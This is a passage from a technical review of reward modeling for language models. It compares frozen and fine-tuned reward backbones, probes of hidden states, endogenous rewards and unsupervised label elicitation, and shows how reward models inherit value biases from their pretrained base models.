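Training on fifty times as many labels raised the frozen model's accuracy on Unified-Feedback by less than two points, apparently because the head had already learned almost all it could from the last hidden state after 8,000 pairs. Over the same range, the tuned model, whose backbone the labels could also change, gained 6 points on Unified-Feedback and 8 on HHH-Alignment.

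*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap with Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, a model that reads both images and text. The training data was 15,000 pairs from RLAIF-V, a set of answers about images labeled by AI models. On the Multimodal RewardBench benchmark, a linear head with 2,048 weights on the frozen backbone reached 57.7%, and full fine-tuning reached 68.6%. Picking the answer to which the backbone assigns a higher probability before any reward training gives 56.3%, so the head on the frozen backbone learned very little from these labels.

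The same head scored much higher, 68.2%, when trained on 15,000 pairs of original and edited image captions. Li and colleagues made these pairs by changing details in the captions, for example turning a red fence into a blue one, and treated the original caption as the chosen answer. Part of this gain is spurious, because one category of the benchmark mostly measures a preference for longer or shorter answers. On the five categories that Li and colleagues consider informative, the head on the frozen backbone scored 54.4% with the RLAIF-V pairs and 58.4% with the edited captions, against 61.3% for full fine-tuning on RLAIF-V. Each score comes from a single training run.

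So the frozen backbone contained information that the head had not learned to use from the RLAIF-V labels. An ordinary pair of answers differs in length, style and many facts, and the head learns from all of these differences together. When a pair differs in only one fact, the label can only reflect that fact.

The head's accuracy also depends on which layer it reads. With the 4-billion-weight version of the backbone, a head on the sixth layer below the top scored 63.3% on the informative categories, and a head on the last layer scored 57.5%. Li and colleagues chose the layer by its score on this same benchmark, so the higher figure is somewhat inflated. Still, the best layer was below the top in all four sizes they tried. The last layer is trained to support next-token prediction, and some information may be harder to read there than further down. Full fine-tuning can bring such information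 up to the last layer, so some of its lead over a frozen head may come from moving existing features to where the head can read them, rather than from learning new ones.

### Human preferences in a frozen text model

In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) tested how well a probe, or small classifier, can predict human choices from the internal states of a frozen network. The network, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, runs every token through its 48 layers four times. The choices came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of conversations in which a person chose one of two final replies.

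Kirin averaged the hidden states over the last 384 tokens of each conversation in a preference pair and fitted a logistic regression to the difference between the two averages. This is the same as training a linear reward head on a frozen backbone with the Bradley–Terry loss. With 2,048 weights and 32,000 training pairs, the probe picked the preferred reply in 61.5% of 8,000 held-out pairs. A small nonlinear network that scored each reply separately reached 64.9%. Always picking the longer reply gave 51.8%.

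The linear probe's accuracy is low but clearly above chance, and errors in the labels limit how high any score can go. Yang and colleagues cite estimates that 20 to 30% of human preference labels are noise. If a quarter of the labels were wrong, a perfect judge would score 75%, and the linear probe's score would be almost halfway between chance and that maximum.

An earlier version of Kirin's paper reported 95.2% accuracy for a nonlinear evaluator and 84.5% for a linear probe, but Kirin has withdrawn both figures. The evaluator read both replies together and had learned to favor whichever came first, and the test always put the preferred reply first. When Kirin swapped the order, the evaluator's accuracy fell to 19.2%. Averaged over both orders, it is 64.7%. The linear probe's 84.5% came from testing it on data derived from its own training pairs. An ordinary reward model scores each reply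 separately, so it cannot learn to favor the first one, but testing on data derived from the training pairs can inflate the accuracy of any head.

Ouro-2.6B-Thinking had been trained further after pretraining. Kirin also tested the base model, in an older version of the experiment that cut off the end of long conversations. The linear probe scored 55.5% on the base model, 56.5% on the Thinking version and 57.0% on a version trained further with reinforcement learning. Only the difference between the base model and the reinforcement learning version was statistically significant. Cutting the conversations had made 7.7% of the pairs identical, and the test counted those as errors for every model. Counting them as half right would raise the base model's score to about 59%. The small amount of information about human preferences that a linear head can extract from this network thus seems to come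 mostly from pretraining.

Other properties are much easier to read. Du, Dong and Ning (2025), in *Latent Thinking Optimization*, trained a small classifier on the hidden states of Huginn-3.5B, which also runs tokens repeatedly through the same layers, to predict whether the model's answer to a problem would be correct. The area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a correct answer gets a higher score than an incorrect one, was close to 1.0 for grade-school arithmetic and about 0.8 for short Python programs. The classifier may have done this partly by recognizing hard problems, since the measure also compares answers to different problems. Correctness is a single property with reliable labels, whereas the choices in HH-RLHF mix helpfulness, harmlessness and the tastes of many raters.

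### A linear model that beat a fine-tuned GPT-2

Gao and Yang (2026), in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, report 66% ranking accuracy on HH-RLHF for a linear reward model and 62% for a fully fine-tuned GPT-2, which seems to show that fine-tuning is unnecessary. The comparison is adequate for their purpose, which was to justify using linear reward models in a method for protecting raters' privacy.

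The two models use different backbones, however. By default, the method takes its features from bge-large-en-v1.5, a separate network trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. It reduces the 1,024 numbers in each vector to 20, so each linear reward model has only 20 weights. GPT-2, from 2019, was pretrained only to predict the next token. The method may lead by four points simply because the newer encoder represents the meaning of a whole text better. Measuring the effect of freezing would require training a linear head on frozen GPT-2 or fine-tuning the encoder.

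### Strong frozen results and their backbones

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most economical of the successful frozen designs. It starts with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions correspond to properties that people can recognize. *SparseRM* counts how often each direction is active in chosen and in rejected answers, and keeps the 128 most skewed toward chosen answers and the 128 most skewed toward rejected ones. It then computes how strongly a hidden state points along each of these 256 directions, and trains a small head on the results.

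With Gemma-2-9B-it as the backbone, SparseRM's head has 0.13 million weights. The other reward models in the comparison used LoRA and trained between 39 and 108 million weights. All learned from about 1,000 labeled pairs per task. SparseRM had the highest ranking accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and beat most of the others on two safety datasets. With so few labels, a small head has an advantage because it is less able to overfit.

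Every backbone in that study was instruction-tuned, and developers train such models to avoid falsehoods and unsafe answers, so it is unsurprising that their hidden states separate true from false and safe from unsafe. The result shows that a few directions in a finished chat model are enough for these tasks, but the chat training may be why those directions are clear.

ArmoRM's frozen backbone was already a reward model. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) took a Llama-3 8B model that others had trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, removed its head and froze the rest. They trained a linear layer to predict 19 separate ratings, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A second small network takes the prompt as input and computes how much each rating counts. The linear layer and this network have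 roughly 6 million weights in total.

On RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 89.0%, compared with 83.6% for the original reward model. On the reasoning questions, the score rose from 86.4% to 97.3%. The backbone's weights did not change, so its hidden states must already have contained the information needed to correct much of what the original head got wrong. The result does not show what pretraining alone provides, because the backbone had already been fine-tuned on preference labels.

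Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović (2024), in *Would I Lie To You?*, compared base models directly with their chat versions. They propose Direct Preference Heads, in which one network both writes answers and scores them, so it can pick the best of several candidates. They train the backbone of their main model, which has 551 million weights, along with the head. They also tested frozen Qwen1.5 models, training only the head and a small network between it and the last hidden state. They measured performance on ordinary task benchmarks, with correct answers as the chosen ones, so the results do not measure agreement with human preferences.

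The chat version scored higher than the base version in all six comparisons. For the models with 1.8 billion weights, the difference was about 3 points on both a collection of language-understanding tasks and a collection of common-sense tasks, and almost 7 on RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions from school exams. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović suggest that the chat models gathered more information at the token that ends a message, where the head gets its input, because they had learned the message format. If so, instruction tuning improved the results with a frozen backbone without teaching the model anything about which answers are good.

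The table summarizes the frozen results. The accuracies come from different tests and are not comparable between rows.

| Frozen backbone | Training after pretraining | Labeled pairs | Trained weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-it | Instruction tuning | 400,000 | Small nonlinear head | 63.8% on Unified-Feedback; 72.1% with LoRA |
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | Instruction tuning | 15,000 | 2,048 | 57.7% on Multimodal RewardBench; 68.6% fully fine-tuned |
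| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | Further fine-tuning | 32,000 | 2,048 | 61.5% on HH-RLHF |
| bge-large-en-v1.5 | Training on text similarity | HH-RLHF | 20 per linear model by default | 66% on HH-RLHF |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | Instruction tuning | About 1,000 per task | 0.13 million | Best of five reward models on TruthfulQA |
| Llama-3 8B reward model | Preference labels | 18 datasets | About 6 million | 89.0% on RewardBench; 83.6% with its old head |
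| Qwen1.5-1.8B | None | Task examples | Head and small network | 46.6% on RACE; 53.3% for the chat version |

With one exception, the high scores come from backbones with instruction or preference training. The results for plain base models, Qwen1.5 and the base version of Ouro (Kirin's 55.5%), are weak. The exception is the paraphrase test of Razin and colleagues, where the head only had to tell agreement from disagreement.

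### How fine-tuning helps and how it harms

Fine-tuning can raise ranking accuracy in three ways. It can strengthen an existing feature, which gives that feature more influence on the score. It can carry information to the last token of the last layer, where the head takes its input. It can also create a new feature. We therefore cannot tell which of these happened from a gap in accuracy between a frozen and a tuned model.

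On RACE, the frozen 1.8-billion-weight Qwen1.5 base model picked the right answer 68.1% of the time when Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović compared the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. A head on its hidden states picked the right answer only 46.6% of the time. The network evidently had information about the right answers that the head could not extract from the last hidden state. In the researchers' own model, whose backbone they trained together with the head, the head reached 62.5% and the probabilities 61.6%.

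The main harm from fine-tuning is the distortion of pretrained features, which Kumar and colleagues proved for simple networks. Yang and colleagues see the same effect in their run with 8,000 training pairs, where the frozen model beat the tuned one by 3.7 points on HHH-Alignment. This is thin evidence, since the lead amounts to about eight of HHH-Alignment's 221 test pairs and the two models were level on MT-Bench. With 40,000 training pairs or more, the tuned model was ahead on every test, so if distortion occurred, the extra data more than made up for it.

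### Keeping the features while training the backbone

Yang and colleagues wanted the benefits of tuning without this damage. Their Generalizable Reward Model keeps the unembedding matrix that developers normally discard. The same hidden states then feed two outputs, a reward head and the original word prediction, and training uses both:

loss = (1 − α) · reward loss + α · text loss

The reward loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The text loss in the version they recommend is

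text loss = −log σ(β log π(chosen | x))

where π(chosen | x) is the probability that the network gives to the chosen answer and β is 0.1. The weight α is only 0.01, or 0.001 when the reward head is linear. If training changed the hidden states so much that the network could no longer predict text, the text loss would rise and push back.

They arrive at this loss by imagining an opponent. Suppose a policy tries to get the highest possible reward while staying close to a reference model π_ref, and the reward model should make the labels likely while leaving this policy as little to gain as possible. The best policy for a given reward r has a known formula:

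π*(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Rewriting the reward in terms of π* turns part of the reward loss into the DPO loss. Under further assumptions, it also turns the opponent's gain into the loss of supervised fine-tuning on chosen answers. The derivation holds if π* is computed exactly from the reward. Yang and colleagues instead use the network's own word predictions, which are connected to the reward head only through shared hidden states, so the derivation motivates their method but does not guarantee that it works.

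With 8,000 pairs, the regularized model scored 69.0% on Unified-Feedback, 71.9% on HHH-Alignment and 69.8% on MT-Bench, higher than both the frozen and the fine-tuned model on all three. With 400,000 pairs, it scored 73.2%, 79.8% and 73.4%. On RewardBench, with Mistral-7B-Instruct as the backbone and 40,000 pairs, a regularized model with a linear head scored 78.3% and an ordinary one 68.2%. With 400,000 pairs, the lead narrowed to 3 points.

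All of these runs used LoRA. Yang and colleagues also trained every weight of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with their method and reached 87.0% on RewardBench. An ordinary reward model with the same backbone and data had scored 84.7%.

The regularized reward models were also harder to exploit. Yang and colleagues used a separate reward model, trained on more data, in place of human raters and had each new reward model pick the best of up to 405 answers. With 7-billion-parameter reward models, the regularized model's picks improved by 1.5 points on the separate model's scale, and the ordinary model's by only 0.5. When they trained a policy with PPO, the ordinary reward models showed overoptimization early on, while the regularized ones kept improving the answers.

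It is less certain that the method works by protecting pretrained features. The text loss uses only the chosen answers, so it also gives the network extra training on what raters like. With 8,000 pairs, the regularized model was almost 3 points better on familiar data too, which protection against distortion would not obviously explain. Whatever the mechanism, a loss that preserves a backbone's features also preserves its biases, and regularized reward models on different backbones still differ in the values they reward.

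Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović limit the changes more directly, by adding a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the current weights and the original ones. The penalty is the same for all changes of the same size, whether or not they affect the text the network would write.

### How far the hidden states move

The direct way to measure representation change is to run the same texts through the backbone before and after reward-model training and compare the hidden states. Differences in ranking accuracy are a poor substitute, because a small change to the hidden states in the right direction can affect accuracy more than a large change in other directions.

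A rough calculation shows how little the hidden states may need to move during fine-tuning. Suppose the hidden state has 2,048 coordinates of typical size 1, which gives it a length of about 45, and the head's weights start as random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.02, a common default, which gives the head a length of about 0.9. To create a score gap of 3 points, the chosen and rejected hidden states each have to move about 1.7 in opposite directions along the head's direction, or 4% of their length. A reward model could therefore go from uninformative scores to confident ones with very little change in its hidden states, so a small change would not prove that everything the model uses came from pretraining.

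Training also affects how much hidden states differ from one another. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* traces poor performance on unfamiliar answers to large variations in the hidden states, which make the scores uneven. In its experiments, policies trained with more robust reward models of 8 billion weights gave answers that were 40% shorter and had a 7% higher win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0. A backbone could keep all its pretrained features and still have hidden states that vary too much, because the scale of those features could grow too large.

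The software library *reward-lens* (2026) tracks how the score gap between two answers builds up from layer to layer. In Skywork-Reward, a single-score reward model with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, the gap reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the layers. In ArmoRM it did so earlier on average, but the depth varied greatly from pair to pair. Li and colleagues found the most readable layers of their frozen backbones further down. The gap in Skywork-Reward may appear late because of reward training or because the head learned to read only the last layer. Running the same analysis with a head trained on the original, frozen backbone would help separate these explanations.

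### What a linear probe can establish

When a linear probe predicts preferences on held-out pairs, the hidden states contain information about those preferences that a weighted sum can extract, but the network may not use it. A language model may represent that an answer is rude and still write rude answers. Even a reward model can leave such information unused, as ArmoRM's backbone did under its old head. To show that a network uses a feature, researchers have to change that feature inside the network and see whether the output changes.

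A probe may also succeed by detecting something that only correlates with the preference. Kirin ruled out the simplest candidates, the length of the reply and the size of the hidden state, which predicted at most 52.9% of choices. Kirin notes that length could still have subtler effects, and that ruling these out would require comparing replies of equal length. The probe could also be detecting topic, tone or format.

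More powerful probes are more accurate, but their accuracy is weaker evidence of what the backbone already represents. A linear head can only weight the backbone's existing features, while a nonlinear network can combine several of them into one that the backbone never computed. The 3.3 points by which Kirin's nonlinear network beat the linear probe could come from the backbone's features or from new ones the network computed. With 400,000 labeled pairs, even a small nonlinear head can learn a good deal by itself, which makes the small improvement from the one on Gemma-2B-it more informative.

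A failed probe proves even less. On RACE, the base model's own probabilities were enough to identify answers that the head could not, and Li and colleagues recovered almost 6 points by reading another layer. The accuracy of a head on a frozen backbone is therefore only a lower bound on what the pretrained network contains, and it can be far too low when the head reads a single position in the last layer.

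## What pretrained models can rank before any reward-model training

A language model can rank answers without a reward head, because its ordinary output provides several kinds of score, though these often disagree. Most published figures come from instruction-tuned models, so they are weaker evidence about pretraining than they seem.

### Three ways to get a ranking

The simplest score is the probability the model assigns to an answer given the prompt, which is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. It works well for short answers in a fixed form, such as the reading-comprehension options in RACE. For free text, it favors shorter answers because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. If each token has a probability of 0.5, a 50-token answer has a log-probability of −35 and a 100-token answer has −69, so the shorter answer scores higher. Dividing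 the log-probability by the number of tokens removes this effect, but common phrasing still scores above unusual phrasing.

A developer can instead put the answer into a prompt that asks for a verdict and read off the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". This is closer to a reward head than it looks. The unembedding matrix has one row of weights u for every token, so

log( P(Yes) / P(No) ) = (u_Yes − u_No) · h

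where h is the hidden state at the end of the prompt (apart from a constant, if the model adds one to each token's score). A prompted verdict is therefore the output of a linear head on the hidden state, with weights that come from language modeling instead of preference labels. The wording of the prompt matters because it determines what the layers below compute at that position.

The newest method derives a reward from the logits, the numbers that the unembedding matrix assigns to the tokens before they become probabilities.

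Researchers at Anthropic applied answer probabilities and prompted verdicts to alignment early on. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Amanda Askell and colleagues gave pretrained models a long prompt of example conversations with a helpful assistant, then tested whether the models preferred the more helpful, honest or harmless of two answers. Larger models did so more often. The HHH-Alignment pairs in the previous section come from this work. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues used verdicts as training data. A language model picked which of two answers better fit a written principle, and these picks replaced human labels for harmlessness. People still labeled helpfulness, and an ordinary reward model learned from both sets of labels.

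### From next-token prediction to a reward

In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that every language model trained on next-token prediction already contains a reward function, which they call the endogenous reward. Their argument uses inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain recorded behavior, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behavior that earns a given reward. Here the behavior is the training text, each token is an action, and the state s is the text so far.

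Many rewards could explain the same text, so the standard method assumes that the writer picks token a after text s with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α). Q(s, a) is the total reward the writer can expect from choosing a, including a bonus for varied choices later, and α sets how random the writer is. A language model computes its token probabilities with the same formula, with logits in place of Q.

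Li, Xu and colleagues then rewrite the objective of inverse reinforcement learning in terms of Q. It turns into the log-probability of the training text multiplied by α, which is what next-token prediction maximizes. The logits of a fully trained model are therefore a solution for Q. To get the reward for a single token, one subtracts the value of everything that comes later:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′), with V(s′) = α log Σ exp(Q(s′, a′)/α)

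Here s′ is the text after adding a, and the sum runs over all possible next tokens a′.

The algebra is sound, but the recovered reward matches the one we care about only if the people who wrote the text were close to optimal for it. People wrote the text on the internet for many purposes, so a reward recovered from it reflects what people tend to write, which may differ from what a reader would choose. The assumption is more plausible for a model fine-tuned on good answers.

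Li, Xu and colleagues also show that the endogenous reward's preference probabilities differ from the true ones by at most αHε/2, where H is the length of the answer in tokens and ε is the largest error in the log-probability of any token. For 200 tokens, an α of 1 and an ε of 0.1, the bound is 10. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the bound gives no guarantee for answers of ordinary length.

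### What the reward adds to plain probability

The same reward has a second form, r(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′), where π(a | s) is the model's probability for the token. When one adds up the rewards of all tokens in an answer, each V cancels against the next, which leaves

r(x, y) = α log π(y | x) + V(x)

Because V(x) is the same for every answer to the prompt x, the plain sum ranks those answers in the same order as their probabilities. So far, the theory gives a new reason to rank answers by probability, the oldest score, but it doesn't change the ranking.

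In the experiments, Li, Xu and colleagues use a weighted sum instead. They multiply the reward of the h-th token by the larger of γʰ⁻¹ and β, because early tokens influence later ones. On the benchmark RM-Bench, they set γ to 0.93 and β to 0.03. The weight falls below one half by the 11th token, and in a 500-token answer the first 49 tokens carry about as much weight as the rest combined. In their other experiments, γ is 0.95 and β is 0, so the first 50 tokens carry more than 90% of the weight. This weighting limits the penalty on long answers, but it makes the score depend mostly on how an answer begins.

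With unequal weights, the V terms no longer cancel. Next-token training also doesn't fully determine them, because adding the same number to all the logits at one position changes V there but leaves every probability unchanged. The score used in the experiments is therefore a heuristic related to the one in the theorems.

### One model, several rankings

Li, Xu and colleagues compared the endogenous reward with prompted judgments from the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used two benchmarks. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model's scores reflect small errors in content and aren't swayed by attractive style. In Multifaceted-Bench, an instruction describes what a particular user wants.

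In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested the model again on a new benchmark of 1,097 sets of four answers in different styles, with prompts written so that only one of the four fits. Li is also the first author of *Generalist Reward Models*. The table gives ranking accuracy, with a trained reward model in the last row for comparison.

| Method | RM-Bench | Multifaceted-Bench | RMGAP |
|---|---|---|---|
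| Endogenous reward | 70.2% | 59.3% | 61.3% |
| Verdict on one answer, yes or no | 64.6% | 47.7% | 66.8% |
| Verdict on two answers | 61.4% | 56.9% | – |
| Ranking of all four answers | – | – | 58.2% |
| Grade for one answer | 44.2% | 34.4% | 43.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | – | 64.7% |

On RM-Bench, the endogenous reward beat every prompted verdict and matched the trained reward model. On RMGAP, the yes-or-no verdict beat the endogenous reward by 5.5 points. Neither method is better in general, so a single benchmark can't show how much a model can rank. The grades did worse than chance on all three tests, probably because many pairs received equal grades, which RMGAP, at least, counts as errors.

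The endogenous reward's accuracy also varied widely across RM-Bench. It reached 84.7% on chat, 15 points above the trained model, but only 56.7% on mathematics and 53.2% on code. On the hardest pairs, where the worse answer has the more attractive style, it scored 49.4%, while the yes-or-no verdict scored 57.8%. One would expect this from a score based on how likely the text is.

Larger models ranked answers more accurately, but not much more consistently. When Zhou and Li had Qwen3-235B rank all four answers at once, its ranking accuracy was 69.8%, compared with 58.2% for the 7-billion-weight model. A newer trained reward model with 8 billion weights reached 70.0%. When Zhou and Li worded each request in three different ways, Qwen3-235B gave the same order for all three only 16% of the time, compared with 58% for the trained reward model. A reward head therefore seems to make rankings more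 consistent even where it adds little accuracy.

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains pairs of responses on chat, reasoning and safety, some of which differ only in a bug or a wrong fact. When prompted to judge the pairs, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 64.5% and GPT-4o scored 84.6%. Both are chat models trained on human feedback, so the increase reflects better pretraining plus any gain from the later training.

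The table has the same problem, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already learned to produce answers that its developers considered good. The probabilities it assigns to answers partly reflect that training, much as an implicit reward model's score reflects preference labels. The high chat score may come more from that training than from pretraining.

### Training a policy on its own probabilities

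Li, Xu and colleagues also used the endogenous reward to train a policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With a fixed copy of the model scoring its outputs, its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Qwen models can improve on such benchmarks even with random rewards. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) mentions this finding as a reason to prefer Llama models for such tests.

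In *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tried the idea on open-ended writing, and the policy drifted toward highly probable, formulaic text. They call this triviality bias. Their version of the reward is the average token log-probability under a model fine-tuned on good writing.

In any context, the expected reward is an average of the possible tokens' log-probabilities, weighted by the policy's own probabilities for those tokens. This average is highest when the policy puts all its weight on the token with the highest log-probability, so a policy that maximized the reward perfectly would always produce the same continuation. In practice, training stops well before that point, and a penalty on policy drift slows movement toward it.

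Their correction compares the fine-tuned model π_s with the same model before fine-tuning, π_b:

reward = log π_s + k (1 − π_s)^λ log(π_s / π_b)

The last logarithm is large for tokens that fine-tuning on good writing made more likely. It has the same form as the score of an implicit reward model, but it comes from examples of good writing rather than preferences. The factor (1 − π_s)^λ makes the correction close to zero for tokens that are already nearly certain.

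If k and λ are both 1, and fine-tuning raises one token's probability from 0.8 to 0.9 and another's from 0.05 to 0.2, their rewards are −0.11 and −1.61 without the correction. With the correction, they are −0.09 and −0.50. The more probable token still gets the higher reward, but by a much smaller margin.

Three language models selected especially good sentences from 10,000 generated texts. The uncorrected reward averaged −1.11 for these sentences and −1.08 for ordinary ones, so it ranked the good sentences slightly lower. The corrected reward ranked them higher, with averages of −0.80 and −0.93. These results suggest that probability is a poor guide to quality among fluent sentences by the same model, which matters for ranking as well as for training.

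Training on the uncorrected reward still helped. On a test of long writing, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 83.1 to 84.5 with the uncorrected reward and to 86.3 with the corrected one. On literature and arts, it improved from 63.1 to 64.6 and 67.8, respectively. Language models graded the texts, and their preferences may resemble the policy's. The correction also needs outside guidance, namely 10,000 good texts collected for fine-tuning and a reference text for each group of answers during training.

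### Models straight from pretraining

Wen and colleagues tested pretraining alone, using Llama models that had received no instruction or preference training. The task was to pick the more helpful and harmless answer from each pair in the Alpaca dataset. Even with Askell and colleagues' prompt, a model with 70 billion weights was right about 50% of the time, no better than chance.

The model nevertheless had the information. Wen and colleagues recovered it with Internal Coherence Maximization, which searches for a set of labels that fit together. The method starts with eight randomly labeled examples and adds the others one at a time, favoring labels that the model can predict from all the other labeled examples. It also resolves contradictions, such as rating A above B and B above A. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on these labels. They did the same for true and false claims from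 TruthfulQA and for right and wrong solutions to arithmetic problems from GSM8K, using the 8-billion-parameter model for GSM8K.

| Method | Alpaca | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted verdict | 50% | 60% | 48% |
| Fine-tuned on its own labels | 68.0% | 90.9% | 77.0% |
| Fine-tuned on GPT-4o's labels | 65.2% | 81.9% | 75.1% |
| Fine-tuned on human or reference labels | 65.5% | 92.0% | 78.1% |

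The model in the second row was fine-tuned without labels for which answer in a pair was better. Fine-tuning changed its weights, but the information needed to sort the answers must have come from pretraining. The 50% accuracy of prompted verdicts therefore greatly underestimates what the model learned in pretraining, as a frozen head's accuracy also can. Wen and colleagues couldn't check whether Llama's pretraining data included the test answers, but they point out that a model that had memorized them would be unlikely to have scored at chance when prompted.

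Labels that always ranked the worse answer first would be just as free of contradictions. The task description rules out this reversed set because it includes the claim that one answer "is more helpful and harmless" than the other, and labels that match the usual meaning of those words are more predictable to the model than reversed ones.

Larger models gain more from the method. On RewardBench, reward models trained on 5,000 pairs labeled this way averaged 69% when built on Claude 3.5 Haiku and 79% when built on the larger Claude 4 Sonnet. These labels worked slightly better than the same number of high-quality human labels with Haiku, but worse on average with Sonnet. Human labels added information that the model's own labels did not on two difficult parts of the benchmark, where Sonnet reached 66% with 5,000 human labels while most of the reward models were close to chance.

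*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for moral judgments. A Mistral-based reward model trained on labels from the same method scored between 71.3% and 75.4%, close to the score of one trained on human labels.

### How many labels unlabeled text can save

Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, measured how far additional training without preference labels reduces the need for them. They started from instruction-tuned Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights. In the first stage, the model learns to write two answers to each prompt, one after the other, with no indication of which is better. In the second stage, it reads a prompt and two answers and learns from preference labels to output "A" or "B".

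With 400,000 pairs in each stage, the larger model scored 85.1% on RewardBench. A model trained only on the labels in the same A-or-B format scored 80.0%, and one with an ordinary reward head scored 74.1%. A small part of the gain comes from label smoothing, which keeps the model from becoming too confident. In a separate test, leaving out the first stage lowered the score by 3.9 points.

The most impressive reduction in labeled data was for summaries. After both stages, a model trained on 3,000 labeled pairs of summaries reached 75.6%, while a reward model trained on all 92,000 reached 77.8%. But the first model had already learned from general preference labels, so unlabeled text alone does not explain the reduction.

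Another experiment separates the two. Each model in it learned from 5,000 labeled pairs of summaries, and they differed only in what came before:

| Unlabeled training before the 5,000 labels | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5% |
| 100,000 general pairs without summaries | 67.4% |
| 100,000 general pairs, including summaries | 71.6% |
| 100,000 pairs of summaries | 74.7% |

Unlabeled text from other tasks accounted for more than half of the largest gain. The backbone was the same in every row and could already write summaries, so the first stage probably added some knowledge and also made existing knowledge easier to use for comparison. *GRAM* also includes a version that doesn't use the preference labels. It ranked answers about as well as the complete model, but it needed the suffix "#Preferred" in the prompt to give a verdict reliably. A follow-up, *GRAM-R²* (2025), uses unlabeled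 data to train a reward model that also writes out the reasons for its choice.

### Choosing which preference to apply

Some preferences are hard to get a language model to apply through prompting alone. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), 14 prompted language models picked the preferred piece of creative writing 53.9% of the time on average, while trained reward models did so 58.2% of the time. Models that were better at reasoning did not pick the preferred piece more often.

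In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how much of such taste people can put into words. They had language models score texts on many written criteria, used real decisions to select and weight the best criteria, and compared the result with a Llama model trained directly on the texts and decisions. The written criteria scored the more upvoted short story higher in 66% of pairs, and the trained model did so in 79%. For papers accepted or rejected by the machine-learning conference ICLR, the figures were 65% and 78%. Training on labels can therefore teach a network distinctions that written criteria leave out, but the comparison does not show whether the network already represented them before that training.

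A written description of what to prefer is sometimes enough to reverse a model's ranking of answers. Li, Xu and colleagues computed the endogenous reward with four different system prompts, each describing a field such as academia or entertainment, and tested it on answers written to suit each field. With the same network weights, the reward was higher for the academic answer in 76.9% of the academic pairs under the academic prompt and in 30.4% under the entertainment prompt.

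Wen and colleagues also built a case in which neither the prompt nor the model's own labels could succeed. They defined every poem that mentions the sun as better than every poem that doesn't, and asked the model only which poem was better. Internal Coherence Maximization did no better than chance. A 70-billion-weight model can easily recognize the word "sun", but nothing in its pretraining or in the question indicated that the word made a poem better, as a handful of preference labels could have.

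## Same preference labels, different pretrained models

To see what pretraining contributes, researchers can train several reward models on the same preference labels, each starting from a different language model. If the reward models disagree in a consistent way, the labels can't explain why. However, the test detects only differences. If all language models favor common words, for example, every reward model built on one may do the same, and comparing them won't show whether the tendency came from pretraining or the labels.

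### A score for every token

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, compared ten leading public reward models using a method they call exhaustive token search. They computed the score of every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens for the reward models built on Google's Gemma 2 and 128,000 for those built on Meta's Llama 3. This produces a complete ranking of one-token answers, including ones that nobody would have thought to test.

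One developer trained two of the ten reward models on the same preference data, using the regularized method of Yang and colleagues. The model built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "love", along with "felicity", "wonder" and "hope". The model built on Llama scored "freedom" highest and also ranked "opportunity" and "discovery" highly.

Both reward models gave very low scores to certain words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues think this probably comes from the preference data rather than pretraining, because such words appear disproportionately often in that data's unsafe or rejected answers.

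To compare all ten rankings, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) uses Kendall's τ, calculated for each pair of reward models. This is the share of token pairs that both models rank in the same order, minus the share that they rank in opposite orders. The paper reports that the choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variance in how far the rankings differed.

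That figure is hard to interpret because reward models with the same base also tended to be similar in size and benchmark rank. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion weights and ranked 2nd, 3rd and 5th on RewardBench. The six Llama-based models had 3 to 8 billion weights and ranked between 10th and 20th. When Christian and colleagues included both base model and benchmark rank in one regression, the coefficient was 0.69 for rank and only 0.05 for base model. But rank may depend partly on the base model, so holding rank constant could hide some of the base model's effect.

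### Agency and communion

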